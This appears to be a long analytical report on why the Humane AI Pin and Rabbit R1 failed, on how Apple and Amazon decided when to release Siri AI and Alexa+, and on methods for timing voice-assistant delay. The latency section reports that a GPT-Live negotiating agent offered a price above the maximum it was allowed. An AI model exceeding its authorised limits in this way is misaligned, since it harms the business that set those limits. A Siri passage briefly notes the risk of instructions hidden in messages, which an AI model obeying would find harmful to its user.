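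The R1's touchscreen had a software fault that a reviewer in 2024 could easily have blamed on the hardware. At launch it didn't respond as a phone's does, and opening the settings menu took a complicated series of presses on the side button. rabbitOS 2 turned it into a normal touchscreen on the same device. The R1's poor battery life was also at least partly a software fault, since Rabbit said its first update greatly improved it. A fault that an update repairs was not in the hardware, but one that remains may still be in the software, because the company may never get round to repairing it. About a year after launch, a Gizmodo writer who used the R1 regularly and liked the direction it was taking still mentioned finding it dead from idling.

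The Pin's heat was harder to fix with an update because it came largely from the laser display. The charging case was a separate problem. In June 2024 Humane told customers to stop using it immediately because of a fire risk. According to MacRumors, the company gave them two free months of subscription but no refund. The maker of an excellent product could have had the same fault in an accessory, so it is more relevant to Humane's finances and reputation than to why the Pin failed.

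The last row of the table, "it has no advantage over a phone", is a judgement that reviewers reach after making observations such as "it was slow" and "it had no timer". Some of them would have judged the Pin differently if it had answered instantly and correctly, so this row can't be counted as an independent fault.

Counting complaints is also a bad way to rank them. Most of the early reviewers tested the same launch software within days of each other, so ten reports of the same bug are closer to one finding than to ten. Reviewers also notice a missing function only when they want to use it. How ordinary the failed tasks were seems more informative. The Pin failed to play a well-known song and to set a timer, which phone owners do without thinking. The R1 failed mostly at completing errands in other companies' apps, the feature that was supposed to set it apart.

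### What the companies knew

Inside accounts, unlike reviews, can sometimes show whether a fault surprised the maker. Before launch, Humane gave Pins to a small group of testers that included the founders' parents and friends, several investors and some employees. According to The Verge, many of them raised concerns. One wrote to customer support that the device was "disorienting" and "frustrating" and listed things from the demonstration videos that it failed to do. A source said the early feedback "ripped through the company like a bullet", but Humane went ahead with the launch.

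The Verge's sources are anonymous, and several senior people had left Humane in the months before the article, some of whom may have resented the company. Still, the tester's message went to customer support before the public launch, so it is better evidence than a later memory of doubts. It is also stronger evidence because the testers were parents, friends and investors. They had every reason to be kind, so if they were frustrated, strangers who had paid $699 were bound to be too.

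Humane did not publicly dispute the faults. On the day the reviews appeared, Bethany Bongiorno, the co-founder and chief executive, wrote that "no gen 1 is perfect". Cuccias said later that the company had known it was "at the starting line, not the finish line". The reviewers had found what the testers had already found, so neither a faulty unit nor prejudice can explain the reviews.

The same article describes a fault that no reviewer could have seen. Once Humane had assigned a Pin to a customer, a limitation at its network partner, T-Mobile, prevented the company from reassigning it, so Humane could not refurbish and resell returned Pins. The company had raised over $200 million, or more than $20,000 for each item it had shipped by August 2024. In February 2025 it sold its intellectual property to HP for $116 million, as Engadget reported, and shut down the service that every Pin depended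 on.

Rabbit said that the R1 ran on a "Large Action Model", or LAM, an AI system that would operate apps and websites for the user, just as a large language model produces text. After the January 2024 keynote, the technology analyst firm Forrester listed the LAM among the notable announcements in *rabbit's r1 Personal AI Device (PAD)* and added, "we are not sure what that actually is". At launch, the only apps the R1 could control were Uber, DoorDash, Spotify and the image generator Midjourney, according to Where's Your Ed At's *Rabbit Holed*. Five months later, Rabbit had still not released the version that was supposed to log in to websites and order dinner or plane tickets, which was due on 1 October 2024.

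Rabbit then released updates steadily, with 16 by September 2024 and over 30 by the middle of 2025. In November 2024 it added Teach mode, which let owners show the R1 how to do a task on a website. Rabbit prepared this feature more carefully than it had prepared the launch. Fortune reported that 20 testers had created more than 400 lessons and discussed problems directly with the company's engineers. By 2025 Lyu's example of something the R1 could do and Siri could not was ordering Diet Coke from Amazon.

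Lyu's explanations of the R1's troubles have varied. In Rabbit's announcement of rabbitOS 2, he acknowledged "a big gap" between users' high expectations and the software the company had delivered. In the same season, he told Tom's Guide that people had blamed Rabbit for failing at things it had never promised. By 2026 he was blaming a shortage of money and staff compared with AI companies that had raised billions, and insisted that Rabbit had not made the wrong bet from an engineering point of view. The admission of a gap is the most credible of these explanations because it went against his interest.

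The shortage of money can't be the main cause, although it was real. Rabbit has raised about $60 million. Humane raised more than three times as much, sold a tenth as many devices and closed first.

By late 2025 Rabbit was struggling to pay its staff. Tom's Guide found that the company had paid wages late since January and had stopped paying several employees and contractors in July, and that three of its 26 staff had been on strike since the beginning of October. Lyu blamed regulations that had blocked a planned launch in India. He has since raised more money and told Wired that the company is healthy, with 15 employees. He also calls the R1 a business success, with a gross margin of 45% to 50% on the hardware. On 100,000 units at $199, that margin would be roughly $9 million to $10 million, from which Rabbit had to pay its staff and run the AI service.

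Rabbit's products have moved away from the R1. Rabbit (2026) announced OS3 in September as an operating system for every device. It runs on models from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and customers now supply their own access keys. Rabbit's next device, which Lyu expects within months, is a small computer for people who write software by describing it to an AI.

### Testing the explanations

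Price is the easiest explanation to examine, because the two devices' prices differ so much. Including its subscription, the Pin cost $987 in the first year, about five times as much as the R1. The R1 sold roughly ten times as many units, so people are evidently more willing to gamble on a demonstration when the price is low. But the R1 attracted much the same complaints, and a lower price didn't rescue the Pin. Humane cut it to $499 in October 2024 to try to increase sales (Fortune, 2025), and four months later the company was gone. The cut is weak evidence, though, because it came half a year after the reviews and, if the subscription stayed at $24 a month, reduced the first-year cost by only 20%. It can't show how the Pin would have sold at $499 from the first day. Price probably explains the number of buyers and, together with the subscription, much of the difference in return rates,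 but it doesn't explain why the devices disappointed the people who bought them.

Heat and poor battery life alone would have been enough to ruin the Pin, since people can't rely on a wearable that gets too hot to run. The evidence suggests that poor battery life alone does not explain the R1's failure. Rabbit reported a large improvement in battery life within a week of the first deliveries, but complaints about missing and broken features continued. A device like this needs a battery that lasts all day, but fixing the battery did not make people want the R1.

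Hostile reviews are another possible explanation. Tom's Guide's *Humane flooded with $1 million in AI Pin returns* argued that no product would sell well once some of the biggest technology reviewers had trashed it. That is surely true of sales after the reviews, and the collapse in new purchases of the Pin from May 2024 fits it. Engadget went further and said that over 1,000 customers had cancelled their preorders once reviews started coming in. It took the number from The Verge's report, which says only that customers cancelled before shipping and gives no reason.

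The reviews can't explain why Humane had so few buyers to begin with. Customers returned more Pins than they bought between May and August, so Humane must have sold more before May than the 7,000 that customers still had at the end. Most buyers had therefore ordered before the reviews or within about three weeks of them. Those orders came to less than a tenth of the first year's goal, after five months of publicity. Fortune notes that the Pin had met intense scepticism since its first video.

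The R1's reviews were almost as bad as the Pin's, but Lyu reports that fewer than 5% of buyers returned it. If that is right, bad reviews alone don't make people return a device they have already bought. The Pin's owners had other reasons for returning it, and the complaints of Humane's testers, who had no reviews to read, suggest what those were.

Reviews may still have done lasting damage to the R1. Its software was much better in 2025 than at launch, but sales apparently did not recover. This could mean that nobody needed the device even when it worked, or that its reputation had been ruined. Jason England of Tom's Guide observed that many publications had moved on after the disappointing launch and never looked again. Phones had also acquired better assistants in the meantime. Relaunching the improved R1 under another name would have properly tested whether its reputation was the problem,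 but nobody did this.

In 2025 Lyu told Engadget that "the biggest barrier" to adoption "is no one wants to carry around two devices", and that people don't trust an AI with some of what they do on a phone, such as banking. The objection to a second device should not have surprised him, because he had said in early 2024, according to Dezeen's *Rabbit reimagines the digital experience with AI-powered R1 device*, that Rabbit had not built the R1 to replace the phone. Jason England had often shown friends the R1 and similar gadgets, and they always asked why such a thing existed when they had a phone.

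### What the Ray-Ban Meta glasses rule out

England's friends asked the same question about the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have sold in the millions. The glasses have a camera, speakers, microphones and access to Meta's AI assistant. EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that makes them with Meta, told investors in February 2025 that it had sold two million pairs since October 2023. Humane released its first video of the Pin and stopped selling it within that same period, and had shipped about 10,000 items by August 2024.

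*What's next for Rabbit?* suggests that a quarterly loss of $4.4 billion at Reality Labs, the Meta division responsible for the glasses, reflects the public's lack of interest in AI hardware. But Reality Labs also makes virtual-reality headsets and spends heavily on research into products that it does not yet sell, so its loss is weak evidence about whether people want the glasses.

Comparing the Pin with the original Ray-Ban Meta glasses helps rule out explanations that treat one feature as enough to doom a device. Like the Pin, the glasses had no screen, were worn on the body, and sent spoken questions to an AI model on remote servers. They also had a microphone and camera that could make bystanders uneasy, and almost everyone who bought them already owned a phone that could do most of the same things. None of these features can have been fatal on its own, so "nobody wants a second device"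 and "it could have been an app" are too simple as explanations.

Several causes survive the comparison, because the glasses differ from both failed devices in many ways at once:

- They have a use when the AI fails. Someone who never speaks to the assistant still has a pair of sunglasses that takes photographs and plays music.
- They take the place of something people already wear. The baseline for them is an ordinary pair of glasses, whereas the Pin and the R1 had to compete with the phone.
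- They cost $299 at launch, without a subscription, and use the owner's phone for their connection.
- They have a famous brand, a large network of opticians' shops, and a maker that can afford years of losses.

One successful product can't separate these explanations, and a sceptic could credit its success entirely to the brand and the shops. The sales figures also don't show how much the AI contributed, because they count a buyer who wanted a camera on a pair of sunglasses the same as one who talks to the assistant every hour. The figures are evidence that people will buy a device with an assistant in it, which is weaker than evidence that people want the assistant.

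The designer Tony Fadell's view that the first AI devices met no real need is compatible with all this. RFID世界网's *iPod之父：为什么我认为苹果依然会引领AI硬件时代？* (2026), a fuller account of his talk, gives a more specific reason. He estimated that fewer than 0.01% of people have ever had a personal assistant. The founders who wanted to sell everyone an assistant already had one, while most of their customers did not know what they would ask it to do. Fadell said he took years to learn to use his own assistant well and to trust that person with his bank and his most sensitive data. He also said that these companies had asked for his help and that he had refused. That would mean he doubted them before they failed, but the only account of this is his own, given afterwards.

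Lyu's description of the R1 supports Fadell on the question of purpose. He told Gizmodo's writer that it was meant to be a cross between a Tamagotchi, a Pokédex and a walkie-talkie, which doesn't identify a task that people need done. Lyu considered Creations, which lets owners make small apps by describing them, the killer feature of rabbitOS 2. Engadget's writer made a working guitar tuner in about five minutes and enjoyed it, but suspected that most people would rather have software that already works. The app for playing YouTube Music was very basic compared with the official phone app.

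The best-supported cause of the Pin's failure is that it was slow and unreliable at everyday jobs. Heat made this worse, as did a price that gave disappointed owners good reason to return it. Whether people would have had a use for a fast, dependable Pin is unknown. The best-supported cause of the R1's failure is that the agent Rabbit had advertised could do very little at launch. An unclear purpose is a more likely cause for the R1 than for the Pin, because the software improved and Rabbit still moved it to computers and phones that people already own.

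At the start of December 2026, Meta released an AI pendant, the Muse Charm, for $299, according to a MacRumors headline. The pendant allows a cleaner comparison because it comes from the same rich company as the glasses, but nobody needs a pendant to see. If people buy it and are still wearing it in summer 2027, it will be much harder to argue that the glasses succeeded only because they were glasses.

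## How to decide whether an assistant is ready to release: Siri and Alexa+

Humane launched the Pin even though testers had warned the company that it was frustrating to use. In March 2025 Apple held back a new version of Siri that also worked only some of the time. A maker can also release an unreliable feature to a limited group. Makers should base this choice on a *release threshold*, the measured performance they require before shipping a feature. Without one, they may base it on an announced launch date instead.

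### Ship, hold back, or release to a few

Shipping early brings in money, which a start-up may need to survive. It also shows the maker what people ask for, which testers can't fully predict when the software accepts any sentence. Customers get to use whatever already works. But people judge a product by their first weeks with it, and the R1's later updates apparently did not revive its sales.

Holding a feature back protects users from its failures and saves engineers from supporting software they plan to replace. But the company then learns only from its own employees' requests, while rivals keep improving. How much waiting hurts the company also depends on what it has said publicly. If it has announced nothing, it can wait as long as it has money.

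A limited release lets the maker test the assistant on real requests while exposing fewer people to its failures. It works best when those people can go back to an older version. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts who forgive faults, though, so their ratings are probably higher than other users' would be.

The threshold should depend on how much time a failure wastes. Suppose a success saves the user *s* seconds over the baseline and a failure wastes *c* seconds. With a success rate of *p*, the assistant saves time on average when *ps* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/(*s* + *c*). The times below are invented, but they show how much this threshold varies.

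| Request | Time a success saves | Time a failure costs | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the podcast a friend sent | 40 seconds | 20 seconds (the user sees the wrong one and searches by hand) | 33% |
| Set a timer | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 50% |
| Put a flight in the calendar | 1 minute | 30 minutes (the time is wrong and the user finds out late) | 97% |
| Read out what is left on a shopping list | 10 seconds | 20 minutes (a second trip to the shop) | 99% |

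An assistant that works 80% of the time is worth having for podcasts and timers, but worse than having no assistant for flights and shopping. A single overall success rate is therefore not enough to decide whether to release it. The maker could release the low-risk features first, or reduce the harm from serious errors, for example by showing the user a calendar entry before saving it.

The break-even rate is also only a minimum, because people who have seen an assistant fail may stop asking it for anything new. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, recalls using the old Siri for little besides reminders, timers, music and messages because its shortcomings had discouraged relying on it, and expects that getting used to a better one will take time.

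### What Apple showed in 2024

Apple (2024) announced Apple Intelligence, a set of generative-AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, on 10 June 2024. The features included a version of Siri that could draw on the user's own messages, calendar and files, see what was on the screen, and act inside apps. In an example from the presentation, described in MacRumors' *'Apple Intelligence' Personal AI Unveiled for iPhone, iPad, and Mac* (2024), a friend texts a new address, the user tells Siri to add it to the friend's contact card, and Siri does so.

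Critics later doubted that the Siri features Apple announced in 2024 had ever existed. A commentary on Thurrott's *What If Siri … Just Worked?* called the announcements "vaporware and lies". Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, denied this in an interview with Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal, *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More* (Stern, 2025). He said that Apple had filmed "real working software", with a real language model and a real search of personal data.

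In March 2025, John Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball, pointed out that Apple had shipped all the Apple Intelligence features it had demonstrated to journalists and delayed those it had shown only on video, including the personalised Siri (summarised in Willison, 2025). Software that works only on prepared requests is good enough for a film, but it may fail when a journalist asks for something else. It is easy to check whether outsiders have seen a feature run in front of them, and in this case that check correctly separated the features that had shipped from those that were delayed.

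Apple then advertised the new Siri before finishing it, showing it in use in a commercial with the actor Bella Ramsey. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, described this to Stern as one round of advertising in October 2024, but *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a MacRumors report that the promotion began with the iPhone 16 in September and ran for several months. Federighi argued that the missing features had taken up only four minutes of a 100-minute presentation. Presentation time is a poor measure of how much they mattered to buyers, since personal knowledge was what set the new Siri apart from the old one.

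### Why Apple held it back

Federighi said in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025) that Apple had expected to release the features by December 2024, or by spring at the latest. On 7 March 2025 the company told Gruber that the features would take "longer than we thought" and that it expected to release them "in the coming year". TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri* printed the statement in full.

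Bloomberg soon reported that Robby Walker, a senior director in charge of Siri, had told staff at an internal meeting that the technology worked properly only "up to two-thirds to 80% of the time". He also said that Apple was aiming for the next version of iOS but might not make it. The figure rests on one leak, because 9to5Mac, an Apple news site, and Siegler, a technology commentator, both took it from Bloomberg. Joswiak later told Stern that the error rate was unacceptable, which is consistent with the figure.

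The figure is hard to interpret without knowing which requests Apple counted. If the team measured requests it had spent months working on, customers would have seen more failures. Federighi's account suggests this, since he said the software worked but failed "as you got off the beaten path", and people can ask Siri for anything. Even taken at face value, an 80% success rate means that someone who makes five such requests a day sees one failure a day on average. At two-thirds, they see five failures every three days. These failures would have mattered little when filming a demonstration, because the crew could shoot a failed request again.

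Federighi blamed the design of the new Siri, for which Apple had planned two versions of the architecture. Apple filmed the first, V1, for the 2024 presentation and then spent months trying to make it work with more apps and search better. According to Federighi, V1's limitations kept it from reaching the quality Apple wanted, however much time the engineers put in, so Apple moved to V2 in the spring. He said that V2 extended the same approach across all of Siri and that V1 was roughly half of it.

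Another 9to5Mac article argued that features which work two-thirds of the time "simply cannot be shipped", and that 80% would not be good enough either. This is too strict as a general rule, since a podcast search that works 80% of the time would save people time. It is about right for the Siri that Apple presented in 2024, which was supposed to act on what it found, because a wrong action can do much more harm than a wrong search result. Apple could perhaps have released the search features without the ability to act. Willison suspected that security was another reason for the delay, though Apple's executives did not give it as one in these interviews. An assistant that reads private email and can also take actions is vulnerable to instructions that a stranger hides in a message. A success rate on ordinary requests doesn't measure this risk.

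### What the advertising cost

Holding the feature back was probably the right decision, but by then people had bought phones with it in mind. In April 2025 the National Advertising Division, which had also looked into Google's Gemini video, recommended that Apple change or drop its claims that certain features were available (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims*, 2025). McKay reports in *Apple Pulls “Available Now” Claim from AI Ads After Watchdog Probe* that the watchdog found the words "Available Now" led buyers to think the new Siri came with the phone. Apple disagreed, but it had already withdrawn the Ramsey video.

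Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI* reports that Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in March 2025 and that seven related cases joined his. Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. A judge gave the deal preliminary approval on 17 July 2026, including an estimated $70 million in lawyers' fees, according to *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims* (Mealey's, 2026). The final hearing is on 24 February 2027. The Next Web noted that Apple still faces other legal claims over Siri.

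The payments give a rough idea of what the promise was worth. Lake (2026) reports in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* that experts for the buyers estimated each had overpaid by $61.06. For about 37 million eligible phones, that is roughly $2.3 billion, nine times the settlement. The buyers' lawyers still expect claimants to receive the full $61.06 or more. With about $180 million left after fees, this can happen only if fewer than 3 million claims come in, or about 8% of the phones. These are one side's estimates, and Apple settled before a trial could test them.

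Disappointed iPhone buyers had few other remedies. Tsai pointed out that returning a phone months later isn't much use, because most people no longer have their old one by then. Return rates, which were informative about the Pin, would therefore have been almost useless for judging Siri.

Apple got into trouble for selling a phone on the strength of a feature that did not yet work, not for waiting to release it. It could have avoided this by saying nothing until the feature had passed its threshold. Federighi seems to have drawn the same lesson. He told Ulanoff in June 2025 that V2 was running inside Apple, and that he would not give a date until it was good enough for people to try.

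### The Siri of 2026

Apple's first plan to use Google's models in Siri also slipped, according to a February 2026 post on Tsai's blog, "Gemini-Powered Siri Features Delayed". Apple introduced Siri AI on 8 June (Apple, 2026), and this time outsiders could try it almost at once in a test version for developers. Google's Gemini now helps power the model behind Siri, according to *Siri AI Hands On*.

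Several reviewers compared the new Siri with Apple's demonstrations. Cult of Mac repeated the three biggest demonstrations from the 2026 presentation with its reviewer's own data and found that nearly all the tests went as well as Apple's. Wirth (2026), in *We Tried The New Siri Beta*, judged the new Siri effectively on par with the 2024 demonstration. Siri worked out what Wirth's Japanese homework was from a conversation with the tutor, estimated from a photograph when Wirth had bought a keyboard, and found the date and price of a device that Wirth had sold online. Wirth also encountered irrelevant answers, misunderstandings and bugs, which he expected Apple to fix before the public release.

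Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026) describes a test of the new Siri on requests from a demonstration of the original, which launched in 2010 as an independent app before Apple bought it. The new version easily handled a request for a romantic Italian restaurant "near my office", which Apple's previous version had always struggled with. OODA Loop's *I tried Siri AI, and so far it actually works*, a summary of The Verge's test, reports that Siri can now copy a list of football games from an email or a badly laid out flyer into the calendar in one go. *The New Siri AI*, a blog post from the same summer, called Siri "reliably intelligent" but found that Apple's dictation still lagged behind. In *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri*, Sparks (2026) reports that Stern found it very good after a week. Sparks agreed but thought Siri would remain limited until other companies'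 apps worked with it.

The largest set of requests came from the technology writer David Pogue, who tried 125. Christoffel reports that Pogue was impressed, and promises "100+ things" that Siri can do. If that were a count of successes, the rate would be at least 80%, the top of Walker's range. But "100+" may just be 125 rounded down, and Pogue's requests were surely a different mixture from Apple's internal ones. Still, Siri could get a favourable review with a success rate that Apple had thought too low to ship, because reviewers who remember the old Siri compare the new one with it.

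Stinson (2026), in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now*, collected complaints from other users on Reddit in November. Siri had failed to turn on lights, to read messages while the phone was locked, and to register commands in certain accents. One shopper asked it to list the items still to buy and found at home that it had left some out. It gave the same incomplete list every time the shopper asked again. This is a serious kind of failure because the answer sounded complete and asking twice would not have exposed the error. Complaints on Reddit can't show how common such failures are, but they show that some ordinary tasks still fail.

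Apple seems to have allowed for this in how it released the feature. It made Siri AI public with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, but as a beta that owners have to switch on themselves. They can go back to the old version, now called Siri Classic. Stinson found no confirmed date for a full launch, and Apple was still adding languages in iOS 27.2. After holding the feature back for two years, Apple chose something close to a limited release, although anyone with a suitable phone can join.

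### Alexa+ and the gradual release

Amazon took longer to release a rebuilt assistant to the public, but let some customers use it much earlier. It first showed an Alexa based on a large language model in September 2023, when Dave Limp, then head of its devices business, talked with it live on stage. Amazon announced the product, Alexa+, in February 2025 but had still not released it a month later, according to CNBC's coverage of Siri's delay, as quoted by the Wisconsin School of Business. The company began a limited early-access programme in the United States that spring and opened Alexa+ to everyone there in February 2026.

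Alexa+ took about 29 months from first showing to general release, and Siri took about 27. Testing with customers evidently did not make the work quick, but it let some of Amazon's customers use the assistant for most of a year before the others. Amazon has followed the same pattern abroad, including in Japan, where Alexa+ arrived in early access in October 2026. People there without Prime will pay the same for it as for ChatGPT, according to 石井 (2026), *プライム会員には追加料金なしの生成AI｢Alexa+｣日本上陸*. Anyone paying separately has to compare it with ChatGPT, while a Prime member gets it at no extra charge and may use it just because it is there.

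Reviews of Alexa+ are mixed, and much of the evidence is about Alexa in general. Hood (2026), in *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026*, praises its more natural conversation and better integration with Fire TV, Amazon's television system. Trock (2026), in *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered*, attributes odd behaviour to recent software changes. Schmid (2026), in *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices*, includes privacy, advertisements and performance quirks among the reasons people give up their devices. Better language models would not remove the privacy concerns or the advertisements, and Schmid's list doesn't show how many people leave for each reason.

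*Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that more than 400 million people had used Alexa for Shopping within a year. That figure is for the assistant inside Amazon's shop, which hundreds of millions of people visit anyway, and not for Alexa+, the household assistant. It also counts a person who tried the assistant once in the year the same as one who uses it every day. The figure does show that people will try an assistant built into a place they already visit, an advantage that neither the Pin nor the R1 had.

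### The argument for shipping early

Rabbit took the opposite approach to Apple. Its plan, which it called "building in public", was to sell the device, listen to its owners and improve it through updates. This was reasonable, because a start-up cannot spend two years perfecting an assistant in secret, as Apple did, and only customers can show it which errands they want done.

Releasing the R1 early partly worked. Its software improved, and sales brought in about $20 million, roughly a third as much as the company has raised in total. If the company had waited, it would have had no sales revenue in the meantime and might have run out of money before the release.

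The claim about learning is weaker. Rabbit improved the battery within a week of the first deliveries, so a few people carrying the device around for a day or two before launch would probably have found the problem. Teach mode, which Rabbit developed most carefully, relied on 20 testers. The company could have learned much of this from a small group without disappointing 100,000 buyers. Humane's example weakens the claim further, because its testers reported the faults and the company shipped anyway.

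Apple's success with the later Siri does not prove that Rabbit should have waited, because Apple had iPhone profits to live on and an older Siri for customers to use in the meantime, and Rabbit had neither. Both companies angered buyers by selling something before it existed. Apple held back the feature but used it to advertise the phone, and Rabbit sold the R1 on the promise of an agent that could do very little at launch. A start-up that has to ship early can avoid this by advertising only the functions that already pass its threshold. Rabbit could have sold the R1 in 2024 as a voice recorder, translator and chatbot, though fewer people would have bought it.

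### Which part of the gap closed

The new Siri shows that a company may eventually ship a product that it could at first only demonstrate. It is harder to tell what made the difference, because Apple changed the model and the architecture and had two more years. The 2024 version already had a language model, a search of personal data and a way to act in apps. V2 was running inside Apple by June 2025 but was still not good enough. The features slipped again in February 2026, after Apple had brought in Gemini, which suggests that a better model was not enough by itself. Apple could separate the effects of the model and the architecture by running the same requests through the new architecture with the old model, but nobody outside the company can.

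Reviews give some indirect evidence. In *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, Viticci (2026) thought that Apple's models felt two years behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, but found the new Siri dramatically better at typical Siri tasks. It understood loosely worded requests and could set several timers from one command. *iOS and iPadOS 27* (Viticci, 2026), published in September, attributes Siri's advantage to being built into the phone, knowing about its owner and being able to use the owner's apps. With this access, a model well short of the best was apparently enough, though the V1 of 2024 shows that an assistant also needs a dependable way of using the access.

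Most of the improvement is in interpreting the request and finding the right personal information. The remaining complaints are mostly about the steps before and after these. Complaints about accents and dictation involve speech recognition. Those about lights, messages on a locked phone and missing support for other companies' apps involve tools and permissions, which a better language model would not fix. The shopping list is an exception, since Siri evidently had the list and still read out only part of it.

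Viticci's reviews also show that an assistant can work as demonstrated and still not be useful to a particular person. Siri AI now does roughly what Apple showed in 2024, but Viticci, who works with agents all day, could not see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions. Most iPhone owners want less from an assistant, and Viticci expects it to be a great success with them. Owners have to switch Siri AI on and can switch back to Siri Classic, so Apple could test that expectation by counting how many people turned it on in September and how many of those still had it on at Christmas.

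## How to measure delay and the time an assistant costs its user

Whether an assistant is quicker than a phone depends on how long its user spends speaking to it, waiting for it, checking what it did and correcting its mistakes. A tester can time all of this without the maker's help. The wait is the easiest part to time, and it is worth timing independently because makers' published figures often leave out part of it.

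### Where the seconds go in a spoken request

Some of the most careful recent measurements of delay come from voice agents built for business calls. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) timed three agents that negotiate freight prices. Two of them, built with the frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, used separate programs for speech recognition, the language model and speech output. The third used GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that takes in speech and produces it directly. A program played the same recordings of one speaker to each agent and measured the time from the end of a line to the start of a substantive reply. Over 77 calls per agent, the median wait was 2.4 seconds with GPT-Live, 2.6 with Pipecat and 3.1 with LiveKit.

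Two other works break down the delay in similar systems. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) times the parts of a hospital receptionist agent. *Voice-Light* (2026) reports on 36 replies to one person speaking through a web browser.

| Stage | Median time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the end of speech | 0.50 seconds | *Voice-Light* |
| | 0.58 seconds usually, but 2.5 seconds in 31% of LiveKit's replies | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
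| Transcription | 0.23 to 0.24 seconds | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| | 0.34 to 0.51 seconds | Qiu and colleagues |
| Network, both ways | 0.19 seconds on one computer, 0.64 through a cloud server | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| Language model, to its first words | 0.34 seconds | *Voice-Light* |
| | 0.68 to 0.69 seconds | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| Tool call | 0.9 to 1.1 seconds extra | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
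| Speech output, to its first sound | 0.22 to 0.24 seconds | Qiu and colleagues |
| | 0.44 seconds | *Voice-Light* |

The rows don't add up to the total wait because some stages overlap. Transcription usually finishes while the software is still checking whether the speaker has stopped, so a faster recogniser would save almost no time. The system in *Voice-Light* also starts composing a reply before it has confirmed that the speaker has finished. Its median wait, measured until the server sent its first sound, was 0.76 seconds. The median was 1.5 seconds for four replies that it could not start early.

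Detecting the end of speech is slow because a short silence may be only a breath. Pipecat waited for 0.2 seconds of silence and split the speaker's lines 513 times, although it joined the pieces before replying. LiveKit waited for 0.55 seconds and split lines only 43 times, but every reply started later. A device with a talk button avoids this trade-off because releasing the button marks the end of speech. Owners of the AI Pin held a button to talk, according to Gizmodo's *Early Reviewers of Humane AI Pin Aren’t Impressed*, so detecting the end of speech probably added little to the Pin's long waits.

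The tool call was the slowest stage in Pipecat and LiveKit, and it took about as long in GPT-Live. The language model has to run twice, once to request the tool and once to put the result into words. The tools in this experiment did little more than check a price or record an agreement, and a tool that has to wait for another company's website would probably take longer. This delay would affect most errands people give a consumer assistant, since even a weather report or a text message needs a tool.

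Makers' own figures leave out some of these stages. Pipecat's and LiveKit's measurements of their own delay were 9% and 22% below what the listener experienced, mostly because they left out the network. OpenAI publishes a delay of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live. Popoca Moran and colleagues found about the same number in the model's own timestamps, but the listener waited three times as long. The audio's trip through the network and OpenAI's service accounted for nearly 1.4 seconds of the difference. Qiu and colleagues report a delay of 0.755 seconds, which covers the language model and the speech output but not the 0.7 seconds of silence that their system waits for first. A caller would therefore wait about 1.5 seconds, even if transcription added nothing.

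Phone apps are slower than figures of this kind suggest. *TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed three of them in March 2026, from the end of a spoken request to the first sound of the reply. The average delay was 1.4 seconds for ChatGPT Voice, 2.3 for Grok and 4.0 for Gemini Live. The same paper lists 1.3 seconds for Gemini Live on a benchmark that times only the servers, and another benchmark, *τ-Voice* (2026), puts the response delay of Google's voice agent at 1.4 seconds. The versions may have differed, but either figure would have led a user of the app to expect a much shorter delay than the one measured on the phone.

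### How to time a finished product

A tester can measure a product's delay from a recording, without access to its internals. *FireRedChat* (2025), a paper on a voice system, did this by playing 25 prepared requests, recording the screen, and measuring the time from the end of each request to the first audible reply. Prepared recordings give every product the same words at the same speed, and they make the end of the request easy to find in the soundtrack. Video at 30 frames a second is accurate to about 0.03 seconds, which is ample for waits of several seconds. But the test included only requests that needed no tool. A tester of a consumer assistant should also include errands, which have the longest waits.

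Delay should be measured up to a usable result, which often comes after the first sound. GPT-Live sometimes opened with a phrase such as "let me check", so its first sound came about half a second before Pipecat's, but there was no clear difference in when the real content arrived. It also often started its answer before the tool had returned a result. In one call, it offered the carrier 24,000 pesos, above the maximum it was allowed, after the tool had rejected the amounts it tried. A test that timed only the first sound would have favored GPT-Live for speaking early. For an errand, timing should continue until the song plays or the message has been sent.

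Testers usually report the median, because a few very slow replies would distort an average. But the median doesn't show how slow the slowest replies are. In the freight experiment, one reply in twenty took at least 4.6 seconds with Pipecat and LiveKit and 4.8 with GPT-Live, against medians of 2.4 to 3.1. Someone who makes ten requests a day has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) each day of getting at least one reply from the slowest tenth.

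A short test can easily miss the slowest tenth of replies. It takes about 30 requests to be 95% sure of including at least one of them, which shows roughly how bad a slow reply is, and around a hundred to estimate where the slowest tenth begins. *TASTE2* took five samples per app. ChatGPT Voice's slowest reply was faster than Gemini Live's fastest, which suggests that it was the faster app, but five samples are too few to estimate how often either one stalls.

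A single median for all requests can also mislead. Pipecat took 1.8 seconds without a tool and 2.8 with one. GPT-Live was slower in both cases but had the lower overall median, because it called a tool in only 33% of its replies, compared with 65% for Pipecat. Testers should report requests that need a tool separately from plain questions. They should also time the first request after a long pause, since some systems start slowly. In Qiu and colleagues' test, the language model took up to 4.3 seconds to begin its first reply, but usually about a third of a second to begin later ones.

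### How long people will wait

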